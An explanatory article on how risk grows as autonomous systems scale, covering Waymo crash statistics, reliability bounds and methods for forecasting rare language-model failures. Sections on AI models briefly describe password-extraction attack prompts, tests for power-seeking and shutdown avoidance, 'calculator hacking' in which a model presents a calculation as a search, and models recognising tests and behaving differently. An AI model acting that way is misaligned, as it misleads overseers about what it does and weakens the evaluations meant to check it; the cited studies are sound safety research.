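# How risk changes when autonomous systems go from prototype to mass deployment

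## From prototype to mass deployment: what changes

An autonomous control system is a machine or program that senses its situation, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, trading programs that place their own orders and AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. In *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, the systems architect Simon Smith (2022) defines such systems by the transfer of decisions, and the authority to make them, from people to a machine. He adds that perhaps nobody fully understands what the earlier reliance on people involved.

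Most of these systems start as a handful of machines, and some end up as thousands. A prototype is one or a few copies that the designers run, or have others run for them, under close supervision and in conditions they choose. A trial puts the system into limited real-world use to produce evidence, with caps on the number of copies, the locations or the users. Mass deployment is the routine use of many copies, mostly by or among people who did not design them. These stages differ in five ways.

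| | Prototype | Trial | Mass deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | One or a few | A capped number | Thousands or more |
| Conditions | Whatever the designers pick | Real ones, within set places or hours | Whatever customers and the public bring |
| Operators | Designers or their staff | Trained staff or selected users | Often people with no part in the design |
| Supervision | A person watches each copy | Staff review each incident | Remote, occasional or none |
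| Stopping it | Someone on the spot switches it off | The designer ends the trial | A central order, a recall, or an appeal to each owner |

Real systems do not change at the same speed in all five rows. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, began in 2009 as the Google self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there that year and 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures in *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The 2020 service looks like a trial and the 2024 service like mass deployment, though no single date separates them. Waymo also expanded the driverless cars' operating domain (the conditions a system is designed to handle) by adding freeways in 2025.

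Yet the company that built the software still runs the fleet, so the fleet remains fairly easy to stop. In 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone. Waymo then also suspended freeway service in other states, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

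Oversight is very different when customers own the systems. Level 2 driver-assistance systems give some idea of how, although they aren't autonomous as defined here, because they steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the manufacturer of a car with such a system may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

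### Failure rate, total harm and the largest single event

Arguments about whether a system is "safe enough" often run three quantities together. One is the failure rate: how often the system fails per mile, hour or query. Another is the total harm to expect over some period, which depends on how much people use the system:

expected harm = copies × use per copy × failure rate × harm per failure

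The first two factors multiply to give exposure, the total amount of use in which a failure could occur. The remaining quantity, the largest harm a single event can cause, does not follow from the other two. A system can have a low failure rate and a modest expected total harm, yet a single event could still ruin its owner.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) divides the product into finer factors for a single decision. It defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm, times the severity of that harm. The second factor is the useful addition because it is the one that supervision changes. If a safety driver catches nine errors in ten, the same software making the same errors does ten times as much harm per mile without the driver. A failure rate from supervised prototypes therefore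 applies to an unsupervised fleet only if it includes the errors that the supervisors caught.

Srivastava and Sah's main case concerns the largest-event quantity. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old, dormant code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff halted the program. The damage one fault could do before anyone stopped it mattered most, and an error rate per trade would have been a poor guide to it. Srivastava and Sah then treat the $440 million as an expected loss and calculate a 98% chance of failure per software installation. This confuses a realised loss with an expected one, and a single event cannot support such a figure.

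### Fifty vehicles and fifty thousand

To illustrate the effect of exposure, suppose that a driverless vehicle averages one serious failure per 10 million miles and drives 40,000 miles a year. Fifty prototypes would drive 2 million miles a year in total, with an expected 0.2 serious failures. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the people running the prototypes have an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) of seeing no serious failures in a year.

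If 50,000 of the same vehicles drive 2 billion miles a year at the same failure rate, the expected number of serious failures is 200 a year, or nearly four a week. The chance of a year without a serious failure is e^(−200), which is effectively zero. To bring the large fleet back to 0.2 expected failures a year, the designers would have to cut the rate a thousandfold, to one failure per 10 billion miles.

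A passenger deciding whether to get in cares about the risk of that one trip, which is the same in both fleets, but a city, an insurer or a regulator has to deal with the 200.

### The Los Angeles figures

Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles also rose, while its crash rate fell. In *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, the Los Angeles Times (2026) used federal crash data to count 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The newspaper reports that the rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026.

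Higher mileage explains most of the rise in crashes. Teoh and colleagues give 0.14 million driverless miles in Los Angeles for 2023 and 5.03 million for 2024. Waymo reported a running total of 37.9 million by the end of 2025, which leaves roughly 32.7 million for that year. Mileage grew about 6.5-fold from 2024 to 2025 while crashes grew about 3.2-fold, so crashes per million miles fell by about half, from about 14 to about 7. These rates are rough because the crash counts may include cars with a human supervisor on board, while the mileage excludes them.

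A change in reporting rules also accounts for some of the fall. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits the driverless car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, as NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). That could remove many incidents from the count. Even under the new rule, the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 Los Angeles crashes of 2026.

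Injury crashes should depend less on the change, which makes them a cleaner illustration. Waymo's published rate for Los Angeles was 0.90 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.86 up to June 2026, by which time its cars had driven a total of 67.1 million miles there. That works out to about 34 injury crashes by the first date and 58 by the second, so the count rose by some 70% in six months while the rate barely moved. Crashes in which an airbag went off rose from 0.21 to 0.28 per million miles, but these rates are based on roughly 8 and 19 crashes, too few to tell a trend from chance.

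A crash also doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed. Just over 80% of this year's reported crashes in the county caused no apparent injury. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. The automated vehicle was the likely main contributor in just 14% of that smaller group.

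Outsiders cannot do even this much for other companies. Amazon's Zoox has had 18 crashes in California this year, but federal rules do not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 18 crashes is a very good record or a very bad one.

### How scale can lower risk

The product above includes only the harm that the new system causes. If the system replaces worse operators, each extra copy also prevents some harm. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figures for all its cities up to June 2026 are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 180 injury crashes, which the company estimates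 is 841 fewer than human drivers would have had.

This benefit depends on how far robotaxi miles replace human ones. Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could shrink the benefit or reverse it, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the driverless crashes they compared with human driving had nobody inside. As a rough calculation, if a share *d* of robotaxi miles replaces human driving, each million robotaxi miles changes the number of injury crashes by 0.67 − 3.77*d*, which is a reduction once *d* passes about 18%. The IIHS rates (0.28 and 1.49) give 19%. This calculation assumes that robotaxis replace average drivers and ignores any risk that added traffic brings to everyone else, so the true threshold may well be higher, though even a much higher one would not require every robotaxi mile to replace a human one. A later section addresses the harder question of how to weigh such reductions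 against new kinds of risk.

Wide use can also reveal faults. In the example above, 50 prototypes would have a serious failure once in five years on average, and 50,000 vehicles would have one about every 44 hours. Suppose one fault causes all these failures, and the designers need a month after the first failure to repair it. The large fleet would have about 16 more failures in that month and then none from that cause. The prototypes might have run for years before anyone discovered the fault. Something similar happened when Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over a software problem that had led some of them into standing water.

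The benefit depends on somebody collecting the reports and acting on them. Smith recounts that US records accumulated 56,000 incidents, including injuries and deaths, between 2005 and 2009 involving infusion pumps, which were widely used in hospitals to deliver fluids and drugs into patients' bloodstreams. The regulator then changed its approach to software validation and safety evidence. NHTSA describes its crash reports for driverless cars as an early-warning mechanism for defects. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS quotes its president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

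### What the simple product leaves out

In practice, the failure rate varies with the conditions and with who runs the system, although the formula treats it as constant. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, although the Austin figure rests on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet deployed, or to other companies. Srivastava and Sah also hold the failure probability fixed as automation increases, but acknowledge that a system making more decisions may encounter more unusual cases.

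The estimate can be corrected by calculating expected failures separately for each set of conditions and adding the results. If half of the 50,000 vehicles go to places where the failure rate is three times as high, the expected number of failures rises from 200 to 400. But the prototypes never went to those places, so the higher rate is hard to know beforehand.

The calculation of clean years also assumes that vehicles fail independently, but vehicles running the same software may not. Dependence can make many failures happen at once without changing the expected total. If the 50,000 vehicles' only failures came from a shared fault with a one-in-ten chance each year of disabling 2,000 of them on the same afternoon, the expected number would still be 200 a year. But nine years in ten would pass without a failure, and in the tenth a city's ambulances would face 2,000 disabled vehicles at once.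 In a fleet of 50 prototypes, the same fault could have disabled at most 50.

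## What a trial can show about rare failures

In the fleet example above, fifty prototypes had an 82% chance of a year without a serious failure. Vehicles ten times worse, averaging one serious failure per million miles, would still have about a one-in-seven chance of driving the same 2 million miles without one. A trial with no serious failures is compatible with many failure rates, so it can only set an upper limit on the rate.

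### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same small probability p of failing in each unit of use (a mile, an hour or a query), and that what happens in one unit has no effect on the next. The chance of n units without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

Assessors conventionally rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so

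95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is easy to misread. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is better than the bound. To work out that probability, an assessor also needs a view, formed before the trial, of how good the system was likely to be.

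California requires 50,000 test miles in each permit phase. If a company drove all of them without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a failure-free phase could not rule out an injury-crash rate nearly sixteen times that of human drivers. The miles provide almost no evidence about rare failures, but they may still be worth driving because they expose common faults and give staff practice.

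The 50,000 vehicles in the earlier example drive 2 billion miles a year, so a failure rate at the upper bound, one in 16,700 miles, would mean about 120,000 failures a year. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment should produce no more than one failure on average, a company would need to test for three times the deployment's mileage without a failure.

### Ultra-reliable software and 275 million miles

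Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical aircraft software needs. A common target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand test rigs running day and night.

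Butler and Finelli also considered the obvious alternatives. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs also need too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which is doubtful.

Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that bears directly on scale. An assessor who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, can give only even odds to another t hours without one. On the same assumption, the probability of s further clean hours is

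t/(t + s)

For a deployment a thousand times as long as the trial, this comes to about one in a thousand.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the classical calculation to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, allowing for deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles. On these figures, no company could establish by test driving how its cars' death rate compared with that of human drivers before putting them into service.

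### What Waymo's mileage settles

By June 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Most of those miles came from a working taxi service, so most of the evidence became available only after deployment had begun.

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Its published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 180 crashes. If those crashes were independent, the 95% interval from chance alone would be roughly 0.58 to 0.78, far below the human rate of 3.77.

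The human crash data are the weaker side of the comparison. Drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones, and the result depends on which roads and crashes they count. Yet the conclusion seems to hold when the method changes. The IIHS study, which used a stricter count, found a reduction of 81%, and Waymo's own figures show 82%. Both results depend on the crashes and mileage that Waymo reports.

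Results for single cities are far less certain. Waymo's figure for Austin is based on two crashes, which are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 88% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

At the 2013 human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would leave the upper bound on the death rate just above the human rate. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was clearly not to blame, but the human rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count has to include this one.

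The table gives the 95% upper bound for different numbers of deaths, and the total mileage at which the bound would fall to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Deaths counted | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed to match the human rate of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

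Waymo has therefore not yet driven enough miles to establish its cars' fatality rate. The national benchmark also makes the cars look slightly better, because deaths per mile are higher on rural roads, which robotaxis hardly use. Testing the cars against a lower benchmark would require more miles.

The low injury rate is a reason for optimism about deaths, but deaths may not fall in step with injuries, because fatal crashes are not a random sample of the crashes that injure people. If Waymo's cars did cut deaths by the same 82%, the expected rate would be about one death per 500 million miles, and the fleet would probably pass the test within a few hundred million more miles, a distance that mass deployment has made realistic.

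### What the count takes for granted

All these calculations treat 271.3 million miles as one long test of one system. Zhao and colleagues describe the underlying model as one of a "finalised" vehicle in unchanging conditions, but real fleets change over time, and so do the conditions they drive in.

Waymo's total began in 2020 and runs across many software versions. Most updates leave most of the software alone, so restarting the count from zero with each version would be too strict. Under that rule, a company that drove 15 million miles a month and replaced its software every month would never have a bound better than one failure in 5 million miles for any version, however large its running total became. Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason to pool miles across versions. A simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, may prevent most dangerous failures and may stay much the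 same while the driving software changes. A company relying on this argument would need evidence that its car works this way.

Test miles are also not always typical of later use. The rule of three applies separately to each kind of condition, so the bound is much looser for conditions that were rare in the trial. If a million test miles without a failure include only 10,000 at night in heavy rain, the trial excludes overall failure rates above one in 333,000 miles, but for rain at night it excludes only rates above one in 3,300. If such conditions make up a fifth of miles after deployment, failures in them alone could reach one in 16,700 miles of total driving, twenty times the overall bound from the trial. Waymo's total mileage has the same problem with freeways, which its driverless service added only in 2025.

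Failures may also cluster. If fifty cars each drive 200 miles a day for 100 days, they cover a million miles. But if fog would trigger a fault in every car at once, the trial provides only 100 days of evidence about that fault. A hundred days without a failure would still be consistent with the whole fleet failing together on as many as one day in 33.

The assessor assumes independence rather than learning it from the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, note that the usual justification is that calls on the system are rare and that its state effectively resets between them. That may suit an emergency shutdown system in a power plant, but it fits a car in continuous traffic poorly. They offer a method for assessors who think independence probably holds but want to allow for the chance that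 it doesn't.

A companion analysis, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), applies this approach to driverless cars and finds, surprisingly, that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a safety bound to grow towards certainty. This is probably because a long run without failures could mean either that the failure rate is low or that the tests kept repeating the same success, and occasional isolated failures help to tell the two apart.

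Companies that test with safety drivers record disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the driver. These happen more often than rare failures, so they are easier to count, and they usually become less frequent over time. Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning a test programme but reject it as a basis for safety claims. A car can need fewer interventions per mile even if its remaining dangerous faults have not been fixed.

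### Adding prior evidence, and its price

Besides a system's test mileage, engineers have design reviews, simulations, and the record of earlier systems that went through similar checks. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to various failure rates before the test, then updates them using the results.

When a trial produces few or no failures, its conclusion depends heavily on the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates beforehand. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may bring in assumptions that nobody can defend. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to limit this danger. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The calculation then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable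 conclusion.

For a record with no failures, the result has a simple form. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The worst case puts every good system at ε and every bad one just above p. After n clean miles, the odds that the system is at least as good as p are then

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

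Zhao and colleagues take p to be the human fatality rate and set ε a hundred times lower. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so testing only has to raise them by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

The classical 275 million miles is between the two because it nearly matches a starting belief of 50%, for which the formula gives 273 million. Someone who starts out 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs no test miles to claim that it is at least as safe. The method reduces the mileage by relying on the prior belief, so the evidence for that belief needs as much scrutiny as the driving record would have had.

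A strong prior can also raise the mileage required after a death during testing. Applying the same theorem to a record with one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million by the classical method. This happens because Zhao and colleagues allow a good car to have a death rate as low as one in 10^15 miles. A death during testing would be astonishing for such a car, so the worst-case calculation treats it as strong evidence that the car is a bad one. That minimum rate is far too low for a count that includes deaths caused by other drivers. If the minimum is almost as high as the engineering goal, the requirement drops to about 500 million miles. The choice of minimum, which most readers of a safety claim would never notice, therefore changes the requirement about threefold.

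The same approach can replace the all-or-nothing treatment of software updates. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company introduces version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

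This last figure follows from what the assessor has claimed, though it looks absurd. The assessor had a strong argument that version A met the engineering goal, but is only 80% confident that version B is no worse than A. A still longer clean record for A eventually makes matters worse, because it suggests that A was exceptionally good and therefore hard to equal. Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a move from one city to another.

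*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a vehicle moves to an easier operating domain, and counts evidence in driving scenarios instead of miles. With 200 clean scenarios in the new domain and none in the old, conservative confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding a thousand clean scenarios from the old domain raises it only to 89.9%. The benefit levels off at a ceiling that depends on how sure the assessor is that the new domain is no harder than the old one.

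These methods can also help a company decide whether to add a few cars. The company needs reasonable confidence that the next stretch of driving will go well, but it doesn't need to know the failure rate for all time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction over a limited future period. Failure-free operation in one stage then supports a longer prediction for the next.

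### Forecasting rare outputs from AI models

The same gap between trial and use exists for language models, since evaluators typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and users then send it billions. But language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because an evaluator can give a model the same input ten thousand times or, in some cases, read off the probability of a particular answer directly. The evaluator can therefore estimate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one.

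*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a forecasting method that starts with the elicitation probability of each test query. This is the chance that the model responds to the query with some specified bad behaviour, and it may be one in a million for a query that never visibly fails.

Next comes a change of scale. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score

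ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a regular pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast a deployment of n queries, they look for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

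Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and reversing the change of scale gives the elicitation probability of the worst query to expect, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (Their printed formula has the sign of b the wrong way round; the version here follows from the line above it.)

An invented example shows how fast risk can grow and how much that growth depends on the slope a, which comes from a line fitted through ten points. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad behaviour. If a is −4, the worst of 100,000 queries will have a chance of about 1.3%. If a is −8, the chance will be about 0.04%, thirty times lower.

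Besides the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast two other measures of risk. Behaviour frequency is how often queries exceed a set elicitation probability. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour, and it can be high even when no single query is dangerous. For example, a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

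Most of their tests concern misuse. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer or a revealing keyword. They also tested for misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a job) and multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and most simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000.

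The next table compares the average error of the misuse forecasts with that of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Tail method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

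An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, would be too large for most engineering, but it matters less here because the probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For the multiple-choice questions, where probabilities were higher, the average error for the worst query was 0.06.

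Jones and colleagues claim their method works across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume, and they acknowledge that their simulated deployments were small enough to serve as test sets. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would require running queries on that scale. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model.

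### When the test set lacks a kind of failure

That assumption of a common source fails more easily than it seems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast error into parts. One is random noise, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another is curvature. If the true tail bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that happened not to appear in the test set. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast is too low.

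This can happen even if the test queries are a fair random sample, because a small sample can miss the rare inputs that matter most. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model has instructions never to reveal a password, and optimised attack prompts make up 0.32% of the inputs. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

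They also tried prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and counted a reply as bad behaviour if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested. This is much worse than in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where 34% of forecasts were too low, but the queries for each substance all came from one generating prompt and were presumably more alike.

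If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting formula can predict the rare behaviour from common inputs alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that forecasts from a small test set are accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the worst leaks.

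Such training needs safeguards because it can improve forecasts by making the model less safe. Removing a rule that blocks updates that would raise the risk scores improved forecasts, but it increased the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also needs examples of the rare inputs during training, so it doesn't protect against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

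### Making rare failures common enough to measure

An evaluator can deliberately provoke failures and then correct for having done so, instead of extrapolating. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show that checking one answer per request can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

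Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they use importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated risk = average of [harmful or not (1 or 0) × probability under the original model/probability under the unsafe model]

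If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to give an answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would most likely include no harmful ones.

Their measurements also weaken the case for relying on any fixed list of test questions. Harmless-looking rewordings that ordinary users might make changed the risk by orders of magnitude. For one request, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and a paraphrase raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues also used a sample of their paraphrases to predict the worst risk on unseen queries. The predictions were good, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size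 of the sample. This supports their estimates for individual queries much more than it supports a forecast to deployment scale. The technique also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

At still lower probabilities, estimation methods become unreliable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in tiny models with one to four layers. Some methods search for inputs that trigger the event and, when they find none, estimate its probability as exactly zero. That estimate is no more reassuring than a short trial without failures. Other methods tend to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be, and that auditors assessing catastrophic risks may reasonably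 prefer a method that overestimates.

Outsiders usually have no access to a model's weights, but they can estimate the probability of extreme behaviours, such as enormously long answers, from its replies alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this with as few as 200 queries, using artificial prompts generated from a distribution they define. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models, but Eshra and colleagues state that these are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

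### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by running new models on conversations that real users had with older ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of past conversations, remove identifying details, cut each off after a user's message and let the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Automatic graders then count the known kinds, and the frequencies serve as forecasts. After release, the same graders run on real traffic, so anyone with the data can check the forecasts.

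In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Their median forecast of misbehaviour rates was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories that allow a comparison, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

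The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The baseline was about as accurate overall, partly because many of the rates were similar for the two models. The simulation was better mainly where the rates had changed, which is when a forecast is most useful.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Changes in what users asked contributed comparatively little. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They warn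 that this finding applies to a series of fairly similar models, not to a model much more capable than its predecessors, which users might put to entirely new uses.

Realism also matters because a model, unlike a car, may recognise a test and behave differently. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of either real or simulated traffic. Clean replies in a recognisable test are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of clean replies in ordinary use.

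AI agents are harder to simulate because they send network requests and edit files. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the outside tools, with access to the relevant code and to records of earlier tool responses. When the second model had all these aids, another model did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

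Sample size still limits what a trial can detect. OpenAI states that its experiments cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 5,000 times daily. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. If each message were a separate conversation, users of the same service would still meet that failure around a hundred times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does, but they accept that this would still miss failures that no old conversation could trigger. OpenAI continues to rely on red-teaming for those. People or programs deliberately try to make the model fail, which can show that a failure is possible but not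 how often it will happen.

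## New conditions and new operators

A trial measures the failure rate for one combination of places, operators and purposes. When any of these changes, the rate can change too, even if the software stays the same.

Waymo's move onto freeways isolates the effect of a new place fairly well, because the main change was the type of road. The operator was the same and already had a good record on city streets.

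### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo spent years preparing to offer freeway trips to the public. In January 2024, it announced that employees would soon take freeway trips with no specialist behind the wheel (Waymo, 2024). It opened freeway trips to public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025. By then, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), the cars had driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests.

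Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Pierre Kreitmann, who directs software engineering at Waymo, as saying that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction work and police activity can be different too. Kreitmann said the company had studied all these cases and made sure the software could handle them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, was more cautious, telling Baron that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

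CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025) also relays Kreitmann's point that critical events happen less often on freeways than on city streets, so each test mile gives fewer chances to see how the software handles them. Suppose that a certain kind of lane closure turns up once in 20,000 freeway miles and that the software mishandles one such closure in a hundred. Two million test miles would include about 100 of these closures, and the cars would have a 37% chance of handling them all correctly. A fleet driving 10 million freeway miles a month would encounter about 500 in that time and mishandle about five.

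Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

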